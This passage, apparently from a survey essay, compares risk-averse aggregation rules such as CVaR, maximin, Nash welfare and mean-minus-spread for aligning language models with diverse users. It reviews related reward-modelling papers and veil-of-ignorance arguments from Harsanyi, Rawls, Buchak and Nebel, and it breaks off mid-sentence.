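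Sakamoto argues that the condition on units is too strong, because it treats a change of notation as a change in how well people live. A planner who switches from dollars to yen can adjust the formula to match. Likewise, a developer who multiplies all utilities by ten can divide β by ten and keep the same ranking. This argument works only if the developer's original unit was meaningful.

### The mean minus the spread

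A simpler rule scores each option by its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiplier of 1.5, A scores 2.92, B 5.12 and C 5.00, so this rule picks B, as several of the other rules do.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to reward models that predict both a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The team therefore added two rough labels per response, for whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. When they chose among candidate responses to 500 prompts, subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation from the mean led to responses that a separate reward model scored higher on average. That supports caution about uncertain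 scores, but an average from one reward model doesn't measure how the least satisfied people fared.

Scoring policies by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation has a serious fault as a rule for serving people. It fails monotonicity, meaning that it can give a policy a lower score than another even though the policy is better for some people and worse for no one. Suppose policy X gives everyone 5, while policy Y gives half the people 5 and the other half 9. Y has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 4 with a multiplier of 1.5 and 3 with a multiplier of 2. Either way it loses to X, which scores 5.

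A smaller multiplier doesn't fix this. With a multiplier of 0.5, Y scores 6 and beats X, but a policy that raises only ten people in a hundred from 5 to 9 scores 4.8 and loses to X. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) confirms that the rule fails this way for every positive multiplier.

The fault arises because the rule matches a worst-case weighted average only if nobody's utility is too far above the mean, as a derivation by Zou and colleagues shows. Under Y, where this condition fails, the rule implicitly gives the people at 5 a weight of 2.5 and the people at 9 a weight of −0.5, so a further gain to someone at 9 lowers the score.

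The rule penalises disagreement, whether or not anyone is badly served. If ninety people are at 5 and ten at 10, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation 1.5. Both figures are the same if ninety people are at 6 and ten at 1, so the rule can't distinguish a minority that is served unusually well from one that is neglected.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean works better when utilities are normally distributed, because CVaR then takes the same form. A multiplier of 1.5 corresponds to an α of about one sixth. The match fails when a population is split into opposing camps, because the distribution then has two peaks. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) describes a modified version of a similar rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance. Under the modified version, an improvement in someone's utility never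 lowers the overall score, though, as with CVaR, it may leave the score unchanged.

### The rules side by side

A rule respects unanimity here if a policy that benefits some people and harms nobody always scores higher.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Protects | Ignores | Respects unanimity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | Nobody in particular | How utility is distributed | Yes |
| CVaR | A, then B, then C as α falls | The worst-served fraction α | Everyone above the tail, and inequality within it | Partly: it never penalises a gain but can ignore one |
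| Maximin | C | The worst-served person | Everyone else | Partly, as with CVaR |
| Entropic value | B at β = 1 | People far below others in utility | Nobody entirely, though people far above the bottom count for little | Yes |
| Nash welfare | B | People close to zero utility | Nobody, but it can't handle negative utilities | Yes, if all utilities are positive |
| Rank-weighted, with positive, decreasing weights | B with Gini weights | People low in the order | Nobody, though the size of the gaps doesn't affect the weights | Yes |
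| Mean minus 1.5 standard deviations | B | Nobody in particular; it favours agreement | Whether a minority is above or below the rest | No |

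## What the bad tail is a tail of

The CVaR formula works on any quantity that varies at random. In the proposal to protect badly served people, each draw is a person, and the outcome is that person's utility. In most papers on "risk-averse" alignment, the draw is something else. In some it is a prompt, so the tail contains the requests a model handles worst. In some it is a response, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. In others it is a guess about what people value, because the developer may have learned the wrong reward.

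A policy can have a good tail in one of these senses and a terrible one in another. Suppose each of four policies gives a utility of 8 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time. All four average 7.2, but the zeros fall in different places. At α = 0.1, their CVaRs are:

| Where the policy gives 0 | Tail over people | Tail over prompts | Tail over responses | Tail over guesses about values |
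|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the same ten people in a hundred, on every prompt | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| To everyone, on one prompt in ten | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| To everyone, in one response in ten to any prompt | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| To everyone, if a guess with a 10% chance of being right turns out true | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |

Each column averages over everything except the quantity in its heading. For responses, this means finding the worst tenth for each prompt and then averaging across prompts. The people column averages over the random variation in the responses each person gets, which a cautious person might not accept. A developer who checked only the tail over responses would not detect that a policy fails the same ten people every time.

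### Responses and prompts

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) used CVaR to make toxic output rarer. Earlier safety methods limited a model's average harmfulness, so very safe responses could offset harmful ones. In each round of risk-averse RLHF, the model continues a batch of prompts and a fixed reward model scores the continuations. The algorithm updates the model on the whole batch at first, then gradually drops the higher-scoring continuations in later rounds until only the lowest-scoring ones remain. A model trained only on its failures from the start has little chance to learn how to produce good continuations.

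Each prompt in the batch gets one continuation, so a low score in the training tail can come from a hostile prompt or an unlucky sample. In the table, this method would penalise both the policy that fails on one prompt in ten and the one that fails in one response in ten.

The team tested it on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both very small by current standards. One task was to continue a film review in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. The last two figures varied considerably between training runs (standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51). The evidence from two toxicity tasks is firmer. Scores for avoiding toxicity on the worst prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83 (standard deviations below 0.08). GPT-J also improved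 on the film reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single run.

These results cover only a tail of prompts, because the team selected the worst prompts by their sentiment or toxicity, before the model had added anything. In one prompt, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then begins a sentence about the acting. The risk-averse model continued that the acting was fantastic. This counted as a success because the reward measured positivity, but a reviewer who wanted help finishing the review would probably not have been satisfied.

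Risk-averse RLHF fixes α during training, so a developer who wants a different degree of caution has to train another model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes α as an input along with the prompt. The model maximises

average over α and prompts x of CVaR_α(G(x, Y)), where G(x, Y) = r(x, Y) − β × log[π(Y | x, α) / π₀(Y | x)].

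Y is a response that the model samples for prompt x, and G is its reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective computes the CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so the tail contains the worst responses to each prompt. The policy that fails on one prompt in ten scores 7.2 under this objective, but it would score 0 if the tail pooled prompts and responses. Liu and colleagues describe risk-averse RLHF with the same per-prompt formula, although its training procedure pools responses across prompts.

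The algorithm samples several responses to each prompt at a given α. A second network predicts z, the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and the algorithm trains both networks together. A small component uses α to blend five sets of adjustments to the language model's parameters, which makes the model about 1% larger. Stating the desired level of caution in the prompt gave weaker control.

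The team trained at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at values in between. There were three tasks: positive film reviews, non-toxic continuations and safe answers to requests covering 19 categories of harm. The main experiments used Pythia-70M, with only 70 million parameters, and the team also tested models of up to 8 billion. For Pythia-70M, the average scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses include:

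| Model | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-averse RLHF at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

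The single model nearly matched models trained separately for each level. Training at α = 0.9, which is close to maximising the average, left the worst fifth of safety responses about three points lower than training at α = 0.1 did. The film-review scores showed a similar pattern but varied much more between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.25 for most trained models. When another language model compared safety responses, it chose those from the separately trained models in 52% to 56% of cases.

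Neither method directly protects a minority of people. The reward r(x, Y) depends on the prompt and the response but not on the reader, so a response gets one score even if a tenth of users would hate it and everyone else would love it. The methods help that tenth only if the reward model happens to give low scores to the responses they hate. A toxicity score also reflects someone's judgement of what is toxic, and the men and women in Ali and colleagues' study differed in that judgement.

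Other recent methods also define the tail over something other than people. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) combines the mean with CVaR to steer an image generator away from its worst images without retraining it. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) applies a risk measure at every token, meaning each word or word fragment the model produces. The bad outcome here is a large departure from the starting model's probabilities, whether or not anyone dislikes the result.

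### Uncertainty about what people value

A developer may also be cautious because the evidence about people's values is thin. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, studied machines that learn a task by watching someone perform it. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so they used Bayesian inference to work out how probable each one is, given the demonstrations. They drew 2,000 reward functions from this posterior distribution and calculated how well a policy would do under each. Their objective combines the mean and the CVaR of these results, with α = 0.05 or 0.01.

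One of their test cases is a factory with ageing machines, where there are no demonstrations, only prior beliefs about costs. Replacing parts is expensive. Leaving old parts in place is probably cheap but has a small chance of being very costly, and the possible cost grows as a machine ages. The policy with the best average never replaced anything. The policy with the best CVaR at α = 0.01 sometimes replaced parts in older machines and always replaced them in the oldest.

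In another case, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, which left the penalty for red squares unclear. When the team measured success by the policy's own return, the most cautious policy still took a shortcut through a red square, since white squares might carry a penalty too. The most cautious policy avoided all red squares when the team instead measured its return relative to the demonstrator's.

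*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) brought the method closer to RLHF by inferring the posterior from preferences between recorded attempts at a task. For language models, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) proposes penalizing drift from the starting model more heavily where the reward model's score is less certain. Its analysis shows that this makes the trained model less likely to be worse than the starting model.

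The CVaR formula is the same whether people's values differ or the developer is uncertain what those values are. Suppose a policy scores 8 for users who want frank answers and 0 for users who want gentle ones. One developer knows that 90% of users want frankness and 10% want gentleness. Another knows that all users want the same thing and is 90% confident that it is frankness rather than gentleness. Both developers calculate a mean of 7.2 and a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.1.

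The reasons for caution are different, though. With a divided population, ten people in a hundred certainly lose out while the other ninety gain. Helping the ten at the others' expense requires an argument about fairness between people. If users all want the same thing, they all face the same risk, and nobody's interests are traded for anyone else's. Caution then requires an argument about how much expected benefit a developer should give up on everyone's behalf to avoid a bad result. A developer can consistently accept one argument and reject the other. For example, they might think the average treats people fairly but still refuse to risk a bad result for everyone when unsure what users want.

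More evidence would also affect the two cases differently. Asking more users would soon tell the second developer what everyone wants, but the first developer's population would remain as divided as before.

Confusing the cases can remove a minority from the tail. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer A to B and 30% always prefer B, and a developer infers a posterior from their pooled comparisons, assuming that everyone shares one reward function. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that score A higher, until those that favour B have negligible probability. A policy that is cautious about the posterior will then ignore the 30%, however small α is.

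### People mixed with other things

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced along with their theorem on Borda scores, comes closer to giving a tail over people. It accounts for *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context, but so are a lapse of attention, the day of the week and the instructions the annotator was following. The method is meant to capture variation that would remain with unlimited data, not uncertainty from having too little.

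Instead of one score per response, the reward model predicts a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and fits them to comparisons with the formula

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If annotators disagree about a response, the model can give it a larger σ. Another version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. A cautious developer then ranks responses by a low quantile of their predicted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01-quantile, which is value at risk, not CVaR. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, it equals μ − 2.33σ, so it is another case of subtracting a multiple of the spread.

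They tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward models were trained on comparisons from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of these by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the training data did not include which standard applied. Each jailbreak prompt had one safe response and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, the model gave the higher score to the answer that annotators had judged more helpful.

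| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, ranked by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

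Ranking by a low quantile cut the categorical model's jailbreak rate by more than half without lowering its accuracy. Compared with the standard model trained on the same data, the reduction was smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%, and accuracy was two points lower. The models' scores also reflected the conflict in the data. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

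The experiment shows that a low quantile can detect a conflict between two labelling standards. It doesn't show that the method protects a minority of annotators, because the hidden context was which standard was applied rather than who applied it. The team also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them. Because the predicted distributions don't record who gave which judgement, a developer can't tell whether the same tenth of people dislike every response or a different tenth each time.

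Later work has examined disagreement between people more directly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict distributions with several peaks, as one might expect when annotators form opposing camps. The model predicted such distributions more often on examples where repeated human ratings disagreed more.

Fang and colleagues added labels to each response for clearing a low bar and a high bar, and these labels determine the response's mean and standard deviation. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing a bar at 0 and a 50% chance of clearing a bar at 1, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so the team generated them with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. The predicted spread therefore depends partly on those systems, not only on how much people differ.

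### What to look for in a paper

The most useful thing to know about a risk-averse method is what it samples inside the risk measure. Liu and colleagues sample a response to a fixed prompt, Brown and colleagues sample a reward function, and Siththaranjan and colleagues sample a hidden context that may or may not be a person. What the method averages beforehand also matters, because if each response's score is already an average across people, no choice of α can recover the low scores of the people that response serves badly.

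## The veil-of-ignorance argument for weighting the worse-off

CVaR began as a rule for one investor facing many possible futures. A developer who applies it to a hundred users treats them like a hundred possible futures of one person, and must therefore explain why caution about risk should carry over to fairness between people. The best-known attempt to do so is the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it, so nobody can favour their own position.

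### One chooser, many possible lives

The argument has three premises:

1. A just way of distributing benefits is one that people would choose if they did not know who they would be.
2. They should assume an equal chance of being anyone.
3. They should choose by the correct rule for decisions under risk.

From behind the veil, a distribution looks like a gamble. Answer A in the running example gives 70 people a utility of 9, 20 people 2 and 10 people 5, so the chooser faces a 70% chance of 9, a 20% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of 5. The standard rule, expected utility, multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results. This gives 7.2 for A, 6.5 for B and 5 for C, so the chooser prefers A. Each score is also the average utility of the hundred people under that answer. The economist John Harsanyi argued in this way in the 1950s that society should maximise average utility.

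In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls kept the veil but rejected the assumption of equal chances. His choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities, so they choose the option whose worst position is best. This rule, called maximin, picks C. Rawls gave two further conditions for using it, which Buchak quotes in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). The choosers must care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the other options must be ones that could leave them far below it. Rawls applied the rule to "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than to utility.

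Harsanyi thought maximin "highly irrational". Maximin and utilitarianism do not always conflict, however. In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) uses an economic model to show that if people's productive abilities differ enough, a utilitarian society gives everyone more well-being than one run on Rawls's principles. A chooser who knew this would prefer the utilitarian society whatever their attitude to risk.

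### Weighing chances by rank

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances but changes the rule for evaluating risk. Her example is a person with a dull, stable job that gives a utility of 4, who could join a risky start-up instead. There is a 20% chance that the start-up fails and leaves the person with a utility of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The expected utility of joining is 4.01, slightly higher than that of keeping the job.

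The same total can be built from the bottom up. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1. It offers an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least another 2 and a 1% chance of another 1, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces each of these probabilities p with a weight r(p). With possible utilities u₁ to uₙ in rising order,

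risk-weighted expected utility = u₁ + the sum, from i = 2 to n, of r(chance of at least uᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁).

A cautious person might have r(p) = p². The weights become 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, the start-up scores 3.1001, and the person keeps the old job. Buchak considers this rational. The value someone places on each outcome and the outcome's probability do not determine how much the bad cases should count against the good ones. The function r must give an impossible benefit a weight of 0 and a certain one a weight of 1, and it must never fall as p rises.

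Behind the veil, chances become shares of the population, so r(p) is the weight of a benefit that reaches only the best-off fraction p. The familiar rules differ in how quickly this weight shrinks:

| Rule | Benefit to everyone | To the best-off 80% | To the best-off 70% | To the best-off 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| r(p) = p² | 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
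| Half average, half CVaR at α = 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under answer A, everyone gets at least 2, the best-off 80% get 3 more, and the best-off 70% get a further 4. With r(p) = p², A scores 2 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.49 × 4 = 5.88. The scores of A, B and C all equal their scores under the classic Gini weights, so a chooser with this attitude to risk would pick that form of rank-weighted welfare.

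Buchak does not discuss CVaR, but it fits the formula, with

r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/α, or 0 where that would be negative.

At α = 0.5, answer A scores 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.4, as before. A chooser with this attitude to risk would maximise CVaR.

### Caution on a stranger's behalf

Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take, so the argument still needs a reason to give the chooser one attitude to risk over another. Buchak bases that reason on how we should choose for other people. In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has a shoulder injury that is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful and a pulled muscle mildly painful. Buchak thinks people may reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk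 they don't know.

Tastes work differently from attitudes to risk. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance has a reason to buy chocolate if most people like it. But the fact that most people would risk the heat is not a good enough reason to impose that risk on a person who might belong to a sizeable minority that would refuse it.

Buchak concludes that when we don't know other people's attitudes toward risk, we should choose for them with the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Choosers behind the veil don't know their own attitudes either, so they all adopt this default and agree on the same distribution.

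The justification rests on the complaints people could make about a choice. Anyone who ends up worse off than they might have been can ask why, and the answer must cite an advantage the choice had in another case. Telling someone in intense pain that it might have been a spasm is a poor answer, so bad outcomes need stronger justification than good ones. But people who do fairly well can also complain if they might have done better, which is why Buchak stops short of maximin.

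The shoulder example is weaker evidence than it seems because it specifies no utilities. A defender of expected utility can reply that ice is the better choice only because intense pain is so much worse than moderate pain. Buchak also admits that nobody can say exactly which attitudes to risk are reasonable. Never travelling by car for fear of an accident is unreasonable, but many milder cases are disputable.

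For a developer using CVaR, this line would determine α. A smaller α means more caution at every p, so if reasonable people's attitudes ranged from α = 0.3 to α = 1, Buchak's principle would require α = 0.3, however few people held that attitude. Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small chances of both very bad and very good outcomes, so adopting the typical attitude instead would have the odd result of giving extra weight to the best-off as well as the worst-off.

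The default may also fail when the number of people can change. The philosopher Mogensen argues that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their risk attitudes in a population of fixed size and gives acceptable results when the size varies.

### The equal-chance assumption

Harsanyi had two reasons for assuming equal chances. The first is an old principle of probability, that someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should treat them as equally likely. The second is the moral reason that equal chances give everyone's interests the same weight from the start.

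In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato object to two interpretations of the probabilities behind the veil. If the probabilities express a chooser's beliefs, different choosers may hold different beliefs and rank the same distributions differently. If equal probabilities instead express a moral commitment to equality, they defeat the purpose of the veil, which was to derive ethics from ignorance with as few moral assumptions as possible. They also doubt that a chooser can imagine being everyone, since she may adopt some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences but presumably not all of them.

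In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects that Buchak's rule requires the choosers to know too much. They would need to know every position under each principle and how many people occupy it, whereas maximin requires information about only the worst position. The number of people in each position depends on which principle the choosers adopt. To work out these numbers for a society that maximises average utility, the choosers would need to predict which wages would fill each necessary job. Those wages depend on how people trade work against leisure, what they know about others' pay and how well labour markets function. Weithman conjectures that nobody could know all this.

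Weithman also answers a reply that Buchak published in 2023. Suppose science did reveal that some arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. Knowing this would not tempt choosers to favour themselves, so Buchak sees no reason to hide it from them. Weithman agrees that they would remain impartial, but thinks basic principles of justice must also let people judge whether their society's class division is just. People cannot use a principle for this if they chose it because of how their society happens to be divided.

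Weithman limits this objection to principles for a society's basic institutions. He leaves open whether Buchak's approach suits narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. Choosing a chatbot's training objective looks more like one of these narrower questions. The developer can survey users, and in the running example the chances behind the veil are just the relative sizes of the three groups. But Weithman's worry about taking facts for granted still applies. If a group is small because earlier versions of the product drove its members away, a developer who assumes an equal chance of being any current user takes the group's size as given.

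### Caution about the chances themselves

A chooser who assumes an equal chance of being each person is certain of the odds. In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) explores a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, in which choosers have beliefs about the odds but are not sure of them.

One coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. A bet that pays $10 on heads seems equally likely to win with either coin, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson argues that it is a form of risk aversion, because the second coin's chance of heads could be 0 or 1, while the first coin's is fixed at one half. If reasonable people have this preference, Buchak's own principle requires the chooser to have it too, but risk-weighted expected utility cannot represent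 it.

Stefánsson therefore uses a different decision theory, in which chances can matter in themselves, even after the outcome is known. For example, if a patient died because the hospital had only one kidney to give, it may matter that the patient had the same chance of receiving it as everyone else. Behind the veil, a person's chance of living at a given level is the share of people who live at that level, so the value of a life at that level can depend on how everyone else is doing. Living well adds more to the total when everybody lives well than when half the population does not.

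Stefánsson's theory is a form of egalitarianism on which equality can be valuable even if it makes nobody's life better. Buchak rejects that idea and holds that only individuals' interests matter, with more weight on those of the worse-off. Stefánsson's theory is also less specific. It allows a life's value to depend on how many people are better or worse off, the size of the gaps between them, or both, so it does not single out CVaR.

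Uncertainty about the probabilities can lead to CVaR more directly. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) describes a pessimist who lacks precise probabilities and decides as if they were unfavourable. CVaR's imaginary adversary also makes the probabilities unfavourable, but only up to a limit. With a hundred people and α = 0.5, a pessimist under that limit would assume a 2% chance of being each of the fifty worst-served people and no chance of being anyone else.

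Equal chances behind the veil are meant to express impartiality, not an estimate that could be wrong, so a chooser who shifts the odds towards the worst-off has already decided to favour them. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak argues that risk aversion is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for Rawls's priority to the worst-off, because risk aversion picks out the ethical facts that should matter.

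### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

The premise that links justice to a single person's choice faces an older objection. Someone who accepts a painful treatment for better health later is compensated for the pain, but someone who suffers for another person's benefit is not. Rawls accused utilitarianism of ignoring this difference by extending one person's principle of choice to a whole society. Chung notes that Rawls made this objection only on behalf of the worse-off. Rawls thought that people who do well under a cooperative scheme are already compensated.

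Survey evidence suggests that most people treat trade-offs between people differently from risks to themselves. In a study by Eric Nord that Buchak cites, participants judging health outcomes gave the interests of the worst-off about five times as much weight as those of the best-off. Most were much less cautious about their own health.

Buchak's theory predicts this gap. People may take whatever reasonable risks they like with their own lives, but the weighting between people follows the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, and most individuals are less cautious than that. However, this explanation makes the argument depend largely on a moral rule about how to treat strangers. Self-interest behind the veil contributes little without that rule, so the veil gives someone who doubts it no reason to put extra weight on the worse-off.

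Rank weights can also be defended without the veil of ignorance. *Relative priority* (Buchak, 2022) argues that the good of people who are relatively worse off counts for more, although neither inequality nor being worse off than others is bad in itself.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, which involves no veil. His aggregation theorem makes three assumptions about choices between gambles:

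- Each person's preferences follow expected utility.
- Society's preferences also follow expected utility.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

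W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and stay the same whichever option is under review. CVaR with α below 1 doesn't have this form, because a person's weight depends on whether they are in the tail.

Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates the conflict with two people and the toss of a fair coin:

| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected utility: Ann, Bob |
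|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Risky | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 4, 4 |

For two people and α = 0.5, CVaR is the lower of the two utilities. However the coin lands, CVaR is 3 for the safe option and 0 for the risky one, so a developer who applies CVaR to final outcomes picks the safe option, even though Ann and Bob both prefer the risky one. A developer who applies CVaR to Ann and Bob's expected utilities picks the risky option, but the resulting distribution of utilities always has a lower CVaR than the safe option would have given.

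A supporter of CVaR who lets people follow expected utility must therefore give up either the ex ante Pareto principle or expected utility for society. Buchak instead drops expected utility for individuals as well. If Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p², each values the risky option at 0.25 × 8 = 2 and prefers the safe one, so the conflict disappears in this case. Nebel shows that the conflict still arises in other cases, even when everyone has the same attitude to risk.

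The theorem gives only limited support to the plain average. Its weights need not be equal, and its utilities are numbers inferred from choices between gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers need not measure how well off people are. Someone who prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000 may dislike the gamble even if the first $500 matters no more to them than the second. The theorem also fails when people disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato report that two people with different utilities who agree on at least one choice can satisfy versions of all three assumptions only if they assign the same probability to every event.

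### From extra weight to CVaR

If we accept an equal chance of being anyone and Buchak's cautious default, the veil argument supports giving the worse-off some extra weight. It does not lead naturally to CVaR, which ignores benefits that reach only people above the tail. At α = 0.1, a chooser would place no value on a 90% chance of a far better life if the worst 10% of cases stayed the same. Buchak leaves open whether a rational person's risk function r may be flat over some range, as CVaR requires, or must always rise with the chance of a benefit.

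Buchak's account of fairness is harder to reconcile with CVaR. She thinks that well-off people can easily accept losing 10 units so that worse-off people gain 20, and can fairly easily accept losing 20 so that others gain 10, but may not be able to accept losing 2,000 so that others gain 10. Between equal numbers of people, even this last exchange would count as an improvement under CVaR, as long as those who lose stay above the tail and those who gain are inside it.

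CVaR also fits Buchak's reasoning badly because it gives everyone in the tail equal weight. If worse outcomes need stronger justification, the worst-served person should count for more than someone just below the cut-off. Weights that decline steadily from the worst-served person to the best-served, as under r(p) = p², fit better.

As the table of weights shows, mixing CVaR with the average gives everyone some weight, but everyone inside the tail still gets the same weight. The veil argument limits the choice of α and of the average's share only to the extent that people can agree on how cautious a reasonable person may be.

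## Choosing under chance for people with different risk attitudes

Choosers behind the veil of ignorance don't know who they will be. A developer knows who the users are, but not how a decision will turn out for each of them, because models sample their answers at random, plans can fail, and forecasts can be wrong. When results differ between people and also depend on chance, a developer who wants to use CVaR has to decide whether to account first for the differences between people or for chance.

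### Before or after the coin lands

In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob could each have a sure 3 or toss a coin that leaves one of them with 8 and the other with 0. Economists call the two ways of scoring these options ex ante and ex post:

ex ante score = CVaR, across people, of each person's expected utility

ex post score = expected value, across outcomes, of the CVaR in each outcome

At α = 0.5, the coin ranks higher ex ante and the sure option ranks higher ex post. The plain average gives the coin 4 whether we average over people or outcomes first, so a utilitarian, as Nebel notes, never has to choose between the two approaches when the population is fixed.

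A language model that samples its answers creates gambles like this one. Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant that comments on their joint work. Ann wants blunt comments and Bob wants gentle ones. A compromise style is worth 3 to each of them, and choosing between the blunt and gentle styles at random corresponds to the coin toss.

If the model makes a new random choice for each of a hundred requests, luck largely evens out. The less lucky of Ann and Bob can expect an average of about 3.7 per request, so the random policy beats the compromise even ex post. If the company instead tosses one coin to decide which of two models to release, either Ann or Bob gets 0 on every request. The ex post score therefore depends on whether the developer treats a single answer or a year of answers as the final outcome.

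In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case about fair lotteries to object to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Ann and one other person could each receive a single dose of medicine, worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it both end with one person at 1 and the other at 0, so an impartial ex post rule ranks them equally. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. It also ranks higher under ex ante CVaR, scoring 0.5, while giving Ann the dose scores 0. A model that always settles an evenly balanced dispute in favour of the same side resembles a planner who gives Ann the dose. Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as the population would, is more like the coin toss because it divides the chances between the sides.

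The ex ante approach has a matching weakness, which the economist Marc Fleurbaey illustrates with climate change in *Assessing risky social situations*. Climate change might benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would have been without climate change. But if everyone has a good enough chance of gaining, nobody's expected utility falls. An ex ante egalitarian must then judge climate change harmless, even though they know they will judge it a catastrophe once it has happened.

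### Conflict under a shared attitude to risk

Nebel gives everyone, including society, the same cautious attitude to test whether Ann and Bob disagree with the ex post planner only because the planner is cautious and they aren't. The worse of two equally likely results gets a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. The same weights apply to the worse-off and better-off of two people within each outcome. An equal mixture of the average and CVaR at α = 0.5 gives these weights, so Nebel's findings apply to the mixture that developers use to repair CVaR.

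Cat and Dan face three prospects, each of which depends on a fair coin:

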